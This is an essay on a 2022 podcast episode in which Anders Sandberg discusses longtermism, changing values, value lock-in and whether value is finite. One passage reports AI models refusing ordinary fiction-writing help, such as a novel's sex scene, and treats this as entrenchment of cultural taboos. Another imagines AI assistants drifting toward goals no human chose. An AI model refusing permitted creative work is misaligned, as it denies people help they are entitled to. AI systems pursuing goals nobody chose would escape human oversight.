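# Anders Sandberg on the Value of the Future: the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode of December 2022

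## The episode, and why the size of the future matters

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies, released the podcast episode *Anders Sandberg on the Value of the Future* on 29 December 2022. In the episode, which runs for 49 minutes and 43 seconds, host Gus Docker and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher then at Oxford University, discuss a few philosophical questions about how good the future could be. It is the last of three conversations with Sandberg released a week apart, according to *Explore every episode of the podcast Future of Life Institute Podcast* on the catalogue site My Podcast Data. The first was about ChatGPT and the second about what humanity could achieve at the limits of physics.

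After a short introduction, the segments run as follows.

| Start | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0:54 | Humanity as an immature teenager | 3:30 |
| 4:24 | How to respond to values changing over time | 14:29 |
| 18:53 | How quickly values should change | 6:05 |
| 24:58 | Whether there are limits to what future morality could become | 4:47 |
| 29:45 | Whether the universe could contain infinite value | 6:15 |
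| 36:00 | How to balance weird philosophy with common sense | 5:36 |
| 41:36 | Lightning round: mind uploading, aliens, interstellar travel, cryonics | 8:07 |

No transcript of the episode is available. The Institute's page has "Coming soon" in its place, so the written record shows which questions the two men discussed, and for how long, but not Sandberg's answers. He has addressed most of the same questions in papers and other interviews, which are available as text.

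### Sandberg and *Grand Futures*

Sandberg studied computer science, neuroscience and medical engineering, and has a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Stockholm University. He then became a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was part of a philosophy department and best known for its work on threats to human survival. His subjects there were low-probability, high-impact risks, human enhancement, the capabilities of future technologies and very long-range futures, according to a biography on the site of Oxford's Big Data Institute. A later podcast episode, unNatural Selection's *Neurotech*, introduces him as a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies.

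Sandberg's book manuscript *Grand Futures* is the work most relevant to the episode. In a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that he began it in November 2016 on a Dutch beach, at a leadership event where participants were supposed to walk in silence and think about their vision. The book is about how rich a surviving civilisation could become, how far it could spread, and how much energy and computation it could command within the limits of physics.

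Sandberg calls his method exploratory engineering. The engineer takes well-established physics, ignores the budget, adds a safety margin where something is uncertain, and works out a design that could exist, even if later engineers would laugh at it. His example, in Hear This Idea's *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures* (2023), is a paper from the late 1930s in which members of the British Interplanetary Society worked out how a solid-fuel rocket could carry a person to the Moon and back. The Apollo engineers built something quite different, but the paper had shown that the trip was possible. The numbers in *Grand Futures* are likewise estimates of what nature permits, whether or not anyone ever does it.

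By 2023 the draft had reached 1,400 pages, and Sandberg thought he was about half done. He then put it aside for another book, *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, on human autonomy in an age of artificial intelligence. When he returned to Docker's Future of Life Institute podcast in mid-2025 for the episode *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, he said he was "rebooting" the older manuscript, which remains unfinished.

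Sandberg wrote it in response to journalists who kept asking how he could sleep while working on the end of the world. He told Hear This Idea that he and his colleagues were in fact optimists, who gave humanity something like a 90% chance of reaching the stars, and that nobody was writing about the 90%. The figure was offhand, but the idea behind it, that people have a strong reason to protect a future that could be very good, is close to the central argument of longtermism.

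### The argument from size

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority; the strong form makes it the most important one. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2022), in *What is longtermism?*, an article for the BBC, made the case for a general audience a few months before the episode. The argument has three premises:

1. **Future people count.** Suffering matters no less because the person who suffers will be born in a thousand years.
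2. **There may be very many of them.**
3. **People alive now can affect whether they live, and how well.**

If all three are true, an action's effects on the far future can make up a large part of what is good or bad about it. How large depends on how many future people there may be. The usual way to handle that uncertainty is to calculate the expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

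In Next Big Idea Club's digest of his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill supposes that humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, about a million years, and that its population falls to a tenth of today's. Even then, he calculates, more than 99% of all the people who will ever live are still unborn. About a hundred billion people have lived so far, which would put the number still to come at around ten trillion. If a policy raised the probability of that future by a tenth of one percentage point, it would add ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. People disagree about whether such calculations should sway anyone, especially when the probabilities are tiny.

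The most direct way to affect all those lives is to prevent an existential catastrophe. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The second half of the definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 extended the idea beyond extinction. Toby Ord (2020), in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure*, gives two examples of such a loss: a collapse of civilisation from which nobody ever recovers, and a global tyranny that uses each new surveillance technology to entrench itself further. Ord, who was a colleague of Sandberg's at Oxford, also retells a thought experiment by Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the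 two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild, and killing them too would prevent all future generations from existing.

So far the argument assumes that twice as many good lives make a future twice as good, but Sandberg isn't sure of this. He told Hear This Idea that if he said to an audience that the future would hold 10^100 people and then corrected the number to 10^101, hardly anyone would feel that the news was ten times as good. Part of the explanation is that human minds can't grasp numbers that large. But he also thinks the value of a very large population may not be proportional to its size, so that after a trillion pleasant villages another one adds little. If he is right, the argument loses less than one might expect. The difference between a large future and a gigantic one shrinks, but the concern about extinction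 rests on the difference between a large future and none, which stays the same.

### Humanity as a teenager

Ord had already used the comparison from the episode's first segment in *The Precipice* (2020), where he treats a million years as a single eighty-year life. Humanity, which he takes to be 200,000 years old, is then sixteen. In Ord's telling, a four-year election cycle is about four hours of that life (strictly, a little under three), and visionaries who look three elections ahead are planning for half a day. MacAskill used the comparison in 2022, writing that most of a teenager's life is ahead of them and that their decisions can have lifelong effects. In his book, he describes humanity as a teenager who "speeds round blind corners, drunk, without wearing a seat belt", a line that Time quoted.

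These ages depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. MacAskill puts the origin of the species at 300,000 years ago, which on the same eighty-year scale makes humanity 24, no longer a teenager. The choice of total lifespan matters far more. If humanity lasts a billion years, it is now about nine days old, and if it lasts a trillion, it is about thirteen minutes old. The age also changes if we count people instead of years. With the million-year lifespan and the reduced population, MacAskill gets five months. Ord does not always use sixteen either. In the opening pages of *The Precipice*, where he considers trillions of years among the stars, he places present-day humanity in its "earliest infancy".

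*If a typical mammalian species survives for ~1 million years*, a comment posted on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after Ord's book came out, raised a deeper problem with treating a species' age like a person's. Someone of seventy can expect to have less time left than someone of twenty, because a person's yearly risk of death rises with age. A species' risk of extinction may not. If that risk is one in a million each year, however old the species is, the probability of surviving another *t* years is roughly e^(−*t*/1,000,000). The expected time remaining is then a million years for young and old species alike, so this model has no stage that corresponds to adolescence.

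Sandberg found the same pattern in civilisations. He collected data on how long past civilisations lasted and found that exponential decay fit best, which means a constant risk of collapse. He allowed for one bias in the data, since historians may not count a society that collapsed at once as a civilisation. He told 80,000 Hours that societies seem to fall from bad luck, with no sign of decadence building up over the centuries, and complained that people anthropomorphise civilisations "way more than is good". Whatever he said to Docker about the teenager comparison, his research gives little support to a reading of it that depends on age.

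The comparison works better for the idea, which Ord credits to the astronomer Carl Sagan, that humanity has become powerful faster than it has become wise. The evidence for the growth in power comes from humanity's survival so far. If natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore be far below 1% per century, and Ord dates the period of serious danger from 1945, when people first built weapons that might cause human extinction. None of this depends on how old humanity is, since a 900,000-year-old species that had nuclear weapons and planned only four years ahead would be in the same position.

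Even on this reading, the comparison is too comforting in one respect. Teenagers' brains usually mature without anyone having to arrange it, and they live among adults who have been through the same thing. Nobody knows of a process that would make a civilisation wiser by default, and humanity has no older civilisations to learn from. Writing in The Philosopher, a reviewer of MacAskill's book objects that picturing humanity as one person turns an obligation to others into self-interest. This seems right, because a reckless teenager mostly endangers her own future, whereas people who take risks with human survival endanger the lives of others, who have no say in it. The comparison therefore can't support the premise that future people count, because it already assumes that premise.

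### A large future and a small one

80,000 Hours asked Sandberg to describe some amazing futures that could plausibly happen. In his first answer, humanity gets its existential risks under control, learns to manufacture with atomic precision, and turns half of the Earth into a wilderness preserve while living in sustainable comfort on the other half. Later generations put up a solar shield to keep the biosphere going as the Sun changes. Meanwhile, others settle the solar system, then other stars, then other galaxies, and some of them build a civilisation large enough to hold its part of the universe together against the expansion of space.

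The stars will last for perhaps 10 to 100 trillion years. After that, Sandberg's civilisation gets its energy from black holes. Matter that falls towards a black hole forms a spinning disk, friction heats the disk, and the heat escapes as radiation, which the inhabitants can collect. For a rapidly spinning black hole, this releases up to about 40% of the energy in the matter's mass, against less than 1% for hydrogen fusion. Any matter will do, including burnt-out stars and spare planets. The civilisation could continue this way until protons decay, as some theories predict they will. Sandberg puts that at more than 10^36 years from now. The whole age of the stars would be about one part in 10^22 of that time.

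In Sandberg's second future, people learn to copy their minds into software, and most of them start living as software. He once calculated that solar panels over part of the Sahara, together with a very efficient kind of computer, could run all of humanity in this form indefinitely, with little effect on the biosphere. The human world would be, in his words, "a little black square on a continent". He thinks this future is slightly unlikely, because someone would eventually get curious about space.

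A civilisation that never left Earth would be enough for longtermism's premise that there may be very many future people, though many people suspect that longtermism depends on science fiction about galaxies. Suppose the Sahara held eight billion minds at a time, each living the equivalent of eighty years, and the panels ran for a billion years, which is roughly how long Earth's biosphere has left. That comes to 10^17 lives, a million times as many as there have been so far. Longtermism would still need the premise that someone alive now can affect whether those lives happen, and a larger number doesn't make that easier to believe.

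Sandberg doesn't think humanity has to pick one kind of future. He knows that many people don't care for the idea of moving galaxies and would like a nice village with cricket and the vicar to tea. Since nobody can be certain which kind of future is best, he would let some people live humbly while others build, much as the Amish live modestly by choice under the protection of the United States.

### What the scale depends on

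The episode's closing lightning round covers four subjects, and three of them bear directly on which of these futures is open.

The Sahara future needs mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, which means preserving a brain, scanning it in fine detail and running the result on a computer. In April 2023 Sandberg told Hear This Idea that researchers had scanned the full wiring of a fruit fly's brain and had more than enough computing power to simulate it, but lacked a way to get from images of sliced tissue to the working parameters of each neuron. He also mentioned a philosophical objection, that software could never be conscious however well it behaved. He doesn't accept it, but if it is correct, the black square in the desert would contain no conscious minds.

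For travel beyond the solar system, Sandberg worries about dust. At close to the speed of light, a probe that hits a single grain suffers something like a small nuclear explosion. Past a certain speed, no shield made of ordinary matter can help, because the energy of the impact overwhelms the bonds between atoms. A civilisation could send many small probes and accept losses, or it could go slowly, but then the machines would have to keep working for a very long time without outside repairs. Either way, he expects robots to go first. They might then raise humans from frozen embryos at the destination, and he told 80,000 Hours that the robot nannies would be a harder problem than the artificial wombs. He thinks animal-level intelligence would probably be enough for the machines that do the mining and building.

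Aliens matter to the size of humanity's future because they may already occupy some of the space humans could expand into. Sandberg likes the economist Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, in which some civilisations expand and stop new intelligent species from arising wherever they go. Humans could only have evolved in a region that no such civilisation had reached yet. For Sandberg, the model's appeal is that it explains both why we see no aliens and why humanity appeared so early in cosmic history. He guesses that humans might start to notice expanding neighbours in a billion years or so. If the model is right, humanity's future could still be large, but other civilisations' territory would limit it. Sandberg is unimpressed by reports of alien craft over Earth because blurry lights have too many other possible explanations.

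Cryonics is the freezing of people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Unlike the other topics, it affects who gets to see the future but not how large the future is, except that it might be useful on slow starships. Even there, Sandberg points out, a long voyage would expose frozen passengers to a lot of radiation. He has signed up for cryonics himself. When an audience member at the Hear This Idea recording asked whether he expected to see a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star, within his lifetime, he said he was hoping to, and admitted that being frozen was a way of trying to cheat.

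## How values should change, and whether morality has a final form

About half of the episode deals with changing values. Robin Hanson, the economist behind the grabby aliens model, explains in a talk on Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* that standard theories of rational choice offer little help with this subject because they separate beliefs, which change with new evidence, from values, which stay fixed.

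### Three kinds of change

"Our values change" can mean at least three things. The first is that people correct a moral mistake. For most of history most societies accepted slavery, and now almost everyone thinks it was wrong. This looks like a correction because slave owners could always see the main reason against slavery, the suffering of the enslaved.

Values can also drift, meaning they change without anyone having a reason to think the new ones are better. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases conversations in which Hanson describes the move from foraging to farming. Farming societies came to prize hierarchy, authority and obedience. Hanson thinks these values spread because the cultures that held them lasted, grew and attracted imitators. That explains why farmers valued obedience without showing that they were right to. Hanson also thinks that as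 societies have become richer, people have partly gone back to foragers' values at home while remaining "hyper-farmers" at work.

Finally, people can discover a new kind of value. Sandberg suggested environmental virtues as an example in an interview with the podcast Hear This Idea. Sustainability became a virtue once humans had a large impact on nature, so a hunter ten thousand years ago wasn't making a moral mistake by giving no thought to the global climate. The virtue belongs mainly to whole societies, since one person's promise not to wipe out a species is rather pointless.

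In practice it can be hard to tell which kind of change has happened. In one of the conversations, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that most people from the past would, on reflection, endorse the end of slavery. Hanson answers with changes that they might never endorse: people have stopped worshipping the old gods, talk back to their elders, and care more about romance than about devotion to family. Many ancient people would see decay in changes that many modern people would call progress. Hanson also thinks that arguments rarely change values, because people mostly go along with their world as it changes. Even if he is right, abolition could still be a correction, since a change can have both economic causes and good reasons. But people's approval of a change today is weak evidence that it was a correction, because the change shaped the people who are judging it.

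### Value that appears in steps

Sandberg suggested in his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours that value may have emerged in steps. The early universe was plasma, with nothing in it to value. Then came complex life, which may have some value of its own, then consciousness, and then creatures that could think about justice. He isn't sure where the boundaries lie. Fish in the Silurian seas, over 400 million years ago, may already have felt pleasure and pain, and some apes seem to have a primitive sense of justice, since unfair treatment annoys them.

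The argument has three premises:

1. New kinds of value have appeared in the past, each when there was a new kind of system that could have it.
2. There is no reason to think that humans are the last such system.
3. A later kind of value may be more important than all the earlier kinds together.

Sandberg concludes that we may have no idea how the universe ought to be organised. We could be like primordial slime that thinks photosynthesis is the greatest value, without knowing that awareness is possible. He says the next level might come in 100 million years, and more could follow.

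The first premise gives him only a short series of steps to extrapolate from. Someone who thinks life without feeling has no value will count two steps, and someone who also thinks justice matters only because of its effects on beings that feel will count one. The series is also selective, because it follows only the line of descent that led to humans. Bacteria have existed for billions of years without taking the second step. Any creature able to ask about moral progress will find such a series of steps in its own ancestry, however rarely evolution produces one.

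The third premise is weaker still. Consciousness does seem more important than life without feeling, but it is far from clear that justice outranks all pleasure and pain. Few people would accept centuries of agony for billions of animals in return for one more fair trial. And consciousness brought suffering as well as happiness, so the next step could bring a new kind of evil.

The second premise is more convincing. Human brains are a tiny sample of the minds that could exist, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they could already have, or understand, everything that matters. The argument therefore makes undiscovered values a serious possibility, which is roughly Sandberg's own claim, but it gives no way to estimate how likely they are.

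One could reply that a value no present person could recognise gives nobody a reason to act now. The AI researcher Katja Grace takes a similar position in her conversation with Hanson, saying that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value. Nobody now holds an unrecognisable value, and nobody could tell which actions would promote it, just as the slime wouldn't have known where to start if it had wanted to bring about consciousness.

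This reply defeats any specific plan to promote unknown values, but it leaves a reason to keep options open. Parents save money for a newborn without knowing what the child will care about. Sandberg reasons similarly on Hear This Idea, where he says that a future with many different complex systems is more likely to produce new kinds of value than one that repeats a single good thing everywhere. The comparison is imperfect because parents can expect to understand most of what their child comes to care about. It would be hard to justify giving up much that matters now for values that may never make sense to us, but they could reasonably be used to choose between two futures that otherwise seem equally good.

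### Endorsing every step

Sandberg suggests a standard for acceptable change when he talks about very long lives. People sometimes object to life extension because someone who lived for thousands of years would become a different person. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that he would be fine with becoming "Anders Prime", who could then become someone else, as long as "we all endorse every step along the way".

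The standard limits how fast people may change, because they can only endorse a change that they have had time to understand. Becoming someone else overnight would fail the standard, while the same transformation over several centuries might pass. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate about improving people's morals by medical means, similarly reports that drastic changes of identity are ethically problematic but milder ones need not be, and that it matters whether people can fit the changes into their understanding of who they are.

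Steps that are each acceptable can still lead somewhere terrible. An example from Hanson can serve as a test, although he uses it to show that nobody knows which of their values are fundamental. Someone who loves a song may not mind if it disappears, as long as people still like hip hop. A hip hop fan may not mind losing the genre, as long as there is still music. A music lover may even accept the end of music, as long as people enjoy something complex and impressive that gives room for skill and expression. If people a few centuries later get all this from competitive accountancy, the person who loved the song would be appalled, even though everyone endorsed the step they took.

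Small losses also add up. If each step preserves 99% of what the previous person cared about, hardly anyone will resist it. But after 500 such steps, less than 1% is left, assuming nothing lost ever comes back.

The first person's objection can't be decisive either. A six-year-old would object to much of what she will care about at forty, and nobody thinks she should have a veto. But by then she will have learned things that explain the change, whereas the people in the musical example only found each loss tolerable. So the standard needs a further condition about reasons, and Sandberg comes close to one in the July 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute podcast. He says people from before the Industrial Revolution would be horrified by gender equality and gay rights, but modern people arrived at these views through a long intellectual and cultural discourse, which makes the change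 valid. The case for gender equality fills "bookshelves" and includes novels, jokes and songs as well as formal arguments, so a visitor from 1700 could at least begin to study it. If Hanson is right that arguments seldom move people, though, much of that discourse may have followed changes that had other causes.

The standard is also harder to apply to a society than to one person. Someone who lives for a thousand years may remember what she gave up, but in a society many of those who would have objected die, and their grandchildren are the ones who endorse the change. Hanson sets a much lower bar for the pace of change. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, and he thinks it could double every year and "we" would still adapt. When Mowshowitz asks who "we" are, Hanson says he means whoever the dominant actors in the economy are. Those actors might adapt very well to changes that most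 people would reject.

### The kindness pill

People often refuse to take even a small step towards values they say they admire. In the 2025 episode, Sandberg mentions a survey in which only 9% of people wanted a hypothetical pill that would make them kinder. The figure comes from *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008), which describes four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve their mental and social traits. Participants were asked how fundamental each of 19 traits was to a person's identity. According to *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), reflexes and rote memory ranked lowest, and empathy and kindness highest. *Putting a Price on Empathy* (Carter, 2015) reports that the fewest people would enhance these last two traits, with 13% willing to take a pill for empathy and 9% for kindness.

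Some of the 91% of people who would not take a pill to become kinder may still want to be kinder. For each trait, participants could say that they would take a pill to improve it, that they wished they were better but would not take a pill, or that they did not wish to be better. *Wanting to Improve (but not artificially)* (2009), a blog post that criticised Hanson's summary of the study, points out that not wishing to be better accounted for only 25% of the reluctance to take a pill across all traits. Fear of changing who one fundamentally is explained 40%, and was much stronger for the traits that people considered most fundamental. Hanson conceded the point in the comments, but regretted that the researchers had not asked about other ways to improve. The study gives no separate breakdown for kindness.

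These results fit Sandberg's view that people fear no longer being themselves. Docker suggests that people may fear being exploited if they become kinder, and Sandberg agrees that this is part of it, but he thinks the fear of no longer being oneself is more general. He also expects political fights over the question, because some people will argue that powerful technologies are too dangerous to leave to anyone who hasn't become saner and kinder.

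The study also found that participants' greater reluctance to change fundamental traits disappeared when a tagline presented a drug as enabling people's fundamental selves instead of enhancing them. Carter doubts that this would work for kindness, because the researchers tested it on social comfort, which people consider less fundamental. The result is still awkward for Sandberg's standard, because if a slogan can change which steps people endorse, whoever writes the slogans has some control over where the steps lead.

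### Value lock-in

A society worried enough about its values drifting might try to stop them from changing at all. This risks value lock-in, where one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time and can no longer be corrected. If a world government had locked in the values of 1700, slavery might have lasted indefinitely.

Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that he likes open-ended futures and finds systems that force everyone to do the same thing "terrifyingly dangerous". He accepts that a singleton, a single authority with the final say over the whole world, might help prevent humanity from destroying itself. But people could lose a lot of autonomy under it, and if its values were even subtly bad, most of the value of the future might be lost.

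In the 2025 episode he describes a milder process, "soft entrenchment", that he thinks AI companies have already started. A language model will help him write a novel until he gets to the sex scene, then refuse. American companies restricted their models because they were afraid of lawsuits and bad reviews, not because anyone had decided that literature should have less sex in it. He guesses that European companies would have been more relaxed about sex and stricter about violence. The Victorians also had taboos, but they didn't build them into software that learns from what people write. If authors leave out whatever the models won't help with, less of it appears online, and the next models, which learn from that text, become even less likely to produce it. People might later decide the restriction was a mistake and find that it had become difficult to discuss.

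Sandberg says there are ways around this. People can run models on their own computers, and smaller developers may be able to compete with the largest ones. He also sees an advantage in having only a few models to keep safe, since that may make it easier to stop people from making biological weapons. Past rulers had no such power over culture. He says the kings and queens of Europe would have opposed the Industrial Revolution if they had foreseen it.

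AI might also make values drift. Sandberg imagines a world in which everyone has helpful AI assistants that negotiate with one another, until the whole system pursues something no human chose, such as ever more nickel from the asteroids. Docker points out that our world would look just as strange to people from 1800. Sandberg answers that our world became strange for human reasons, while the pursuit of nickel would come from interactions between programs that might not even be conscious. He doesn't share the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's confidence that competition between AI systems would naturally lead to the best future. He would like people to take ethical advice from smarter machines, but also to argue with them about it.

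### A narrow target

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) defends a claim similar to Sandberg's that a subtle error could lose us most of the future. He compares the best futures to a small island that a ship could easily miss. As a rough illustration close to his own views, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk to survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. He suspects that improving the surviving futures is harder, however, so he puts the two tasks in the same range of priority.

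The target could be so narrow because the value of a future may be more like a product than a sum. If six factors all matter and each is at 70% of its best level, the product is only about 12%. On this model, a world order with one small flaw loses little value, but one with several flaws loses most of it. So does one with a single flaw in something that everything else depends on, such as filling the galaxy with software minds that turn out not to be conscious.

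A future that achieves only a small percentage of the possible value can still be very good. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse points out that our own world without any harm or pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, and that it would be wrong to think of such a future as barren. A narrow target also may not be hard to hit if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but engineers who aim at flight build aeroplanes all the time.

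Although MacAskill believes in a narrow target, he, like Sandberg, opposes picking a course and sticking to it. He thinks we have "almost no idea" what the best futures would look like, and that committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. Instead he wants humanity to reach what he calls viatopia, a condition from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

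One proposal for such a condition is the long reflection, a period in which a safe humanity works out what is valuable before it takes any irreversible steps. In his conversation with Grace, Hanson objects to plans of this kind. If people in 1960 had decided to think about computers for 20 years before building any more, he says, they probably wouldn't have come up with much, because some things can only be learned by doing them. Sandberg's argument about steps strengthens this objection. If new kinds of value need new kinds of minds, then the old kinds of minds can't discover them by reflection, just as the slime couldn't have discovered later values by thinking about photosynthesis. A long reflection would therefore have to include reversible experiments, perhaps even with new minds. Someone would also have to prevent irreversible ones, and that authority might become the singleton that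 Sandberg fears.

Hanson would rather accept the change. *The future of values* says that, if past trends continue, our distant descendants' values will be as strange to us as ours would be to our distant ancestors. Hanson thinks our ancestors took that risk with us, and it would be unfair to deny our descendants the same freedom. He is more afraid of a civilisation that prevents large changes, never leaves the solar system and slowly decays. This is a good argument against freezing present values, but a weaker one for letting them change without limit, because the people who now approve of the risk our ancestors took are the ones it produced. Hanson has also become more worried about drift. In the later interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says that cultural evolution was humanity's superpower and "we broke it".

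None of this settles whether morality has a final form. If new values come only from new kinds of minds, a civilisation with limited matter would eventually run out of new minds and therefore new values, but perhaps only after an unimaginably long time. Sandberg told Hear This Idea that people may still be arguing about what to optimise in billions of years, and that they could hedge their bets. Some galaxy clusters could run endless copies of the happiest mind ever found, which he imagines as a mouse discovering a piece of cheese. Others could have pleasant villages, and others vast minds thinking deep thoughts. Suppose the clusters are divided equally, one of the three groups is right, and what the other two build is worthless. The hedge would still secure a third of the achievable value, more than three times the value of a surviving future in MacAskill's illustration.

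## Whether the universe could contain infinite value

A third of the achievable value is a definite amount only if the achievable value is finite. A third of infinity is still infinity, and adding or subtracting a finite amount doesn't change it either. Bostrom (2011) shows in *Infinite Ethics* why this is a serious problem for anyone who judges actions by the total amount of good and bad in the world. Cosmologists think that space may well go on forever, with planets throughout. If it does, there are almost certainly infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, so neither saving nor killing a million people would change the total. Bostrom calls this result "infinitarian paralysis".

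The problem comes from the total being infinite, not from humanity being small. Adding to an infinite total doesn't change it. But if a finite universe had 100,000 other planets where a holocaust had also happened, the one on Earth would still have added millions of deaths to the total.

Sandberg's fullest written answer is *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021). He wrote the preprint with David Manheim, then at the nonprofit 1DaySooner, after hearing a presentation by MacAskill. They leave open whether the universe as a whole is infinite, but argue that accessible value, meaning value that a decision made now could causally affect, must be finite if current physics is right.

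### The limits of economic growth

Sandberg and Manheim begin with the world economy, which produces about $100 trillion a year. If it grew by 2% a year for 100,000 years, it would become 1.02^100,000, or about 10^860, times as large. Nothing travels faster than light, so over that period humanity could reach little more than the Milky Way. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and, with its surroundings, has a mass of some 3 × 10^42 kilograms.

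They then make a series of increasingly absurd assumptions in favour of growth. In the most generous, people settle the whole galaxy at once and turn all of its mass into human beings of 70 kilograms each, who need no food, air or gravity. That makes about 4 × 10^40 people. Each of them produces a googol (10^100) dollars of value every year for 100,000 years, for a total of

4 × 10^40 × 10^100 × 10^5 = 4 × 10^145 dollars.

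To turn this into a growth rate, they treat it as the return on an investment. The most that humanity could invest today is the present value of all its income, which is about $5 × 10^15 at a 2% discount rate. (The preprint gives ten times that amount, apparently by mistake, but this barely changes the results.) The investment grows by a factor of 8 × 10^129. The natural logarithm of that factor is 299, and dividing by 100,000 years gives about 0.3% a year. The other assumptions give lower rates.

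| What becomes of the galaxy | Total value in dollars | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| All of it becomes plutonium, at $5.24 a milligram | 1.5 × 10^49 | 0.075% |
| 4 × 10^40 people each produce $1 million a year | 4 × 10^51 | 0.08% |
| Each produces as much as the whole world does today | 4 × 10^59 | 0.1% |
| Each produces 10^100 dollars a year | 4 × 10^145 | 0.3% |

An economy that really grew at 2% would overtake the annual output of the last of these galaxies in about 14,700 years. For that growth to continue for the full 100,000 years, each person would have to produce about 10^833 dollars a year.

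Over longer periods, the speed of light limits how much matter people can reach. After *t* years, they can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of *t* light-years, so the matter within reach grows at most with *t*³. A quantity that grows as *t*³ has an annual growth rate of about 3/*t*, which is 2% in year 150 but only 0.03% in year 10,000. Anything that grows by a constant percentage each year, however small, must eventually exceed it.

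Sandberg and Manheim conclude that economic growth can be at most polynomial in the long run, meaning that it can be no faster than some fixed power of time. This doesn't quite follow from the limit on matter, because people can arrange the same matter in better ways, and the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the amount of matter, a point made in the preprint's appendix. The conclusion also depends on the judgement that nobody's work could be worth anything like 10^833 dollars a year, which is very plausible but isn't a law of physics.

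If they are right, one common reason for caring less about the far future becomes much weaker. Economists often discount future benefits because money invested now would grow in the meantime. At 2% a year, a benefit 100,000 years away would count 10^860 times less than the same benefit today. But no investment can grow that much, so over such periods this argument supports only a very low discount rate. Other reasons for discounting, such as the risk that the future never comes, are unaffected.

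### From physics to a finite ranking

The general argument covers value of any kind, and it starts from limits on space, time and information.

The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to catch up with them. The cosmological event horizon, the distance beyond which we can never reach anything from here, is about 14.5 billion light-years away. We can see much further than that because light from more distant regions set out long ago. The observable universe has a radius of about 46.5 billion light-years, so only about 3% of its volume is still within reach, even at the speed of light.

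The distance to the horizon is *c* ∫ d*t*/*a*(*t*), taken from now to the end of time, where *c* is the speed of light and *a*(*t*) is the factor by which space has stretched. The integral is finite if space stretches fast enough, which requires the ratio of pressure to energy density in whatever dominates the universe to be below −1/3. Sandberg and Manheim cite measurements of −0.98 ± 0.06 for dark energy.

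The time available for value is also limited, though very long. Protons probably decay, black holes evaporate, and in the end only isolated particles remain, too far apart to affect one another. Long before then, nobody would be left to value anything.

That leaves the possibility of packing infinite value into a finite region. They rely on the Bekenstein bound, which limits the information in a sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* to an amount proportional to *R* × *E*. Storing more in the same space takes more energy, and with enough energy the region collapses into a black hole. For the reachable universe, the bound is about 8.3 × 10^121 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible states, so there are at most about 10^(2.5 × 10^121) of them. Physicists have proposed several such bounds with different values, but the argument holds as long as one of them is finite.

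Sandberg and Manheim think of value as something that guides choices. One state of the world is better than another if you would, or should, choose it. If there are *N* states, the best can be at most *N* − 1 steps above the worst. They say it doesn't matter whether value is objective or exists only in people's minds, because anyone who acts on it has to represent it in a brain or a machine, and those are finite as well.

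But we can't learn how high the steps in the ranking are by counting them. People often say that a human life is infinitely more valuable than any material good. If they mean it, a single step might be infinitely high.

### Outranking without infinity

Such a preference is lexicographic, meaning that any amount of one good outranks every amount of another. The name comes from dictionaries, where every word that starts with A comes before every word that starts with B.

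Suppose there are three goods, A, B and C, where one unit of A outranks any amount of B, and one unit of B outranks any amount of C. In a finite universe, there is a largest number of units of any one good that the universe can hold. Call it *M*. One unit of B then only has to be worth more than *M* units of C, and one unit of A more than *M* units of B and *M* units of C together. Finite values can meet both conditions.

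The weights in the preprint don't quite work. C has a weight of 1, B a weight of *M* + 1 and A a weight of *M*² + 1. If *M* is 10, the weights are 1, 11 and 101. Ten units of C and ten of B then score 10 + 110 = 120, which is more than the 101 for a single unit of A, although A is supposed to outrank them.

The weight of A should be (*M* + 1)², or 121 in this example. The two lesser goods can score at most *M* + *M*(*M* + 1), which equals (*M* + 1)² − 1, so they always fall one short. If *M* is 9, the weights are 1, 10 and 100, as in ordinary decimal notation, where nine tens and nine units can't reach a hundred. The same method works for any finite number of goods, so the conclusion still holds despite the mistake.

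Sandberg and Manheim illustrate the point with fruit. The mass of the Milky Way would make about 2 × 10^43 bananas, so a human life that is worth more than any possible number of bananas only has to be worth slightly more than 2 × 10^43 of them. If a banana is likewise worth more than any possible number of blueberries, a life is worth roughly 10^89 blueberries, which is still less than a googol.

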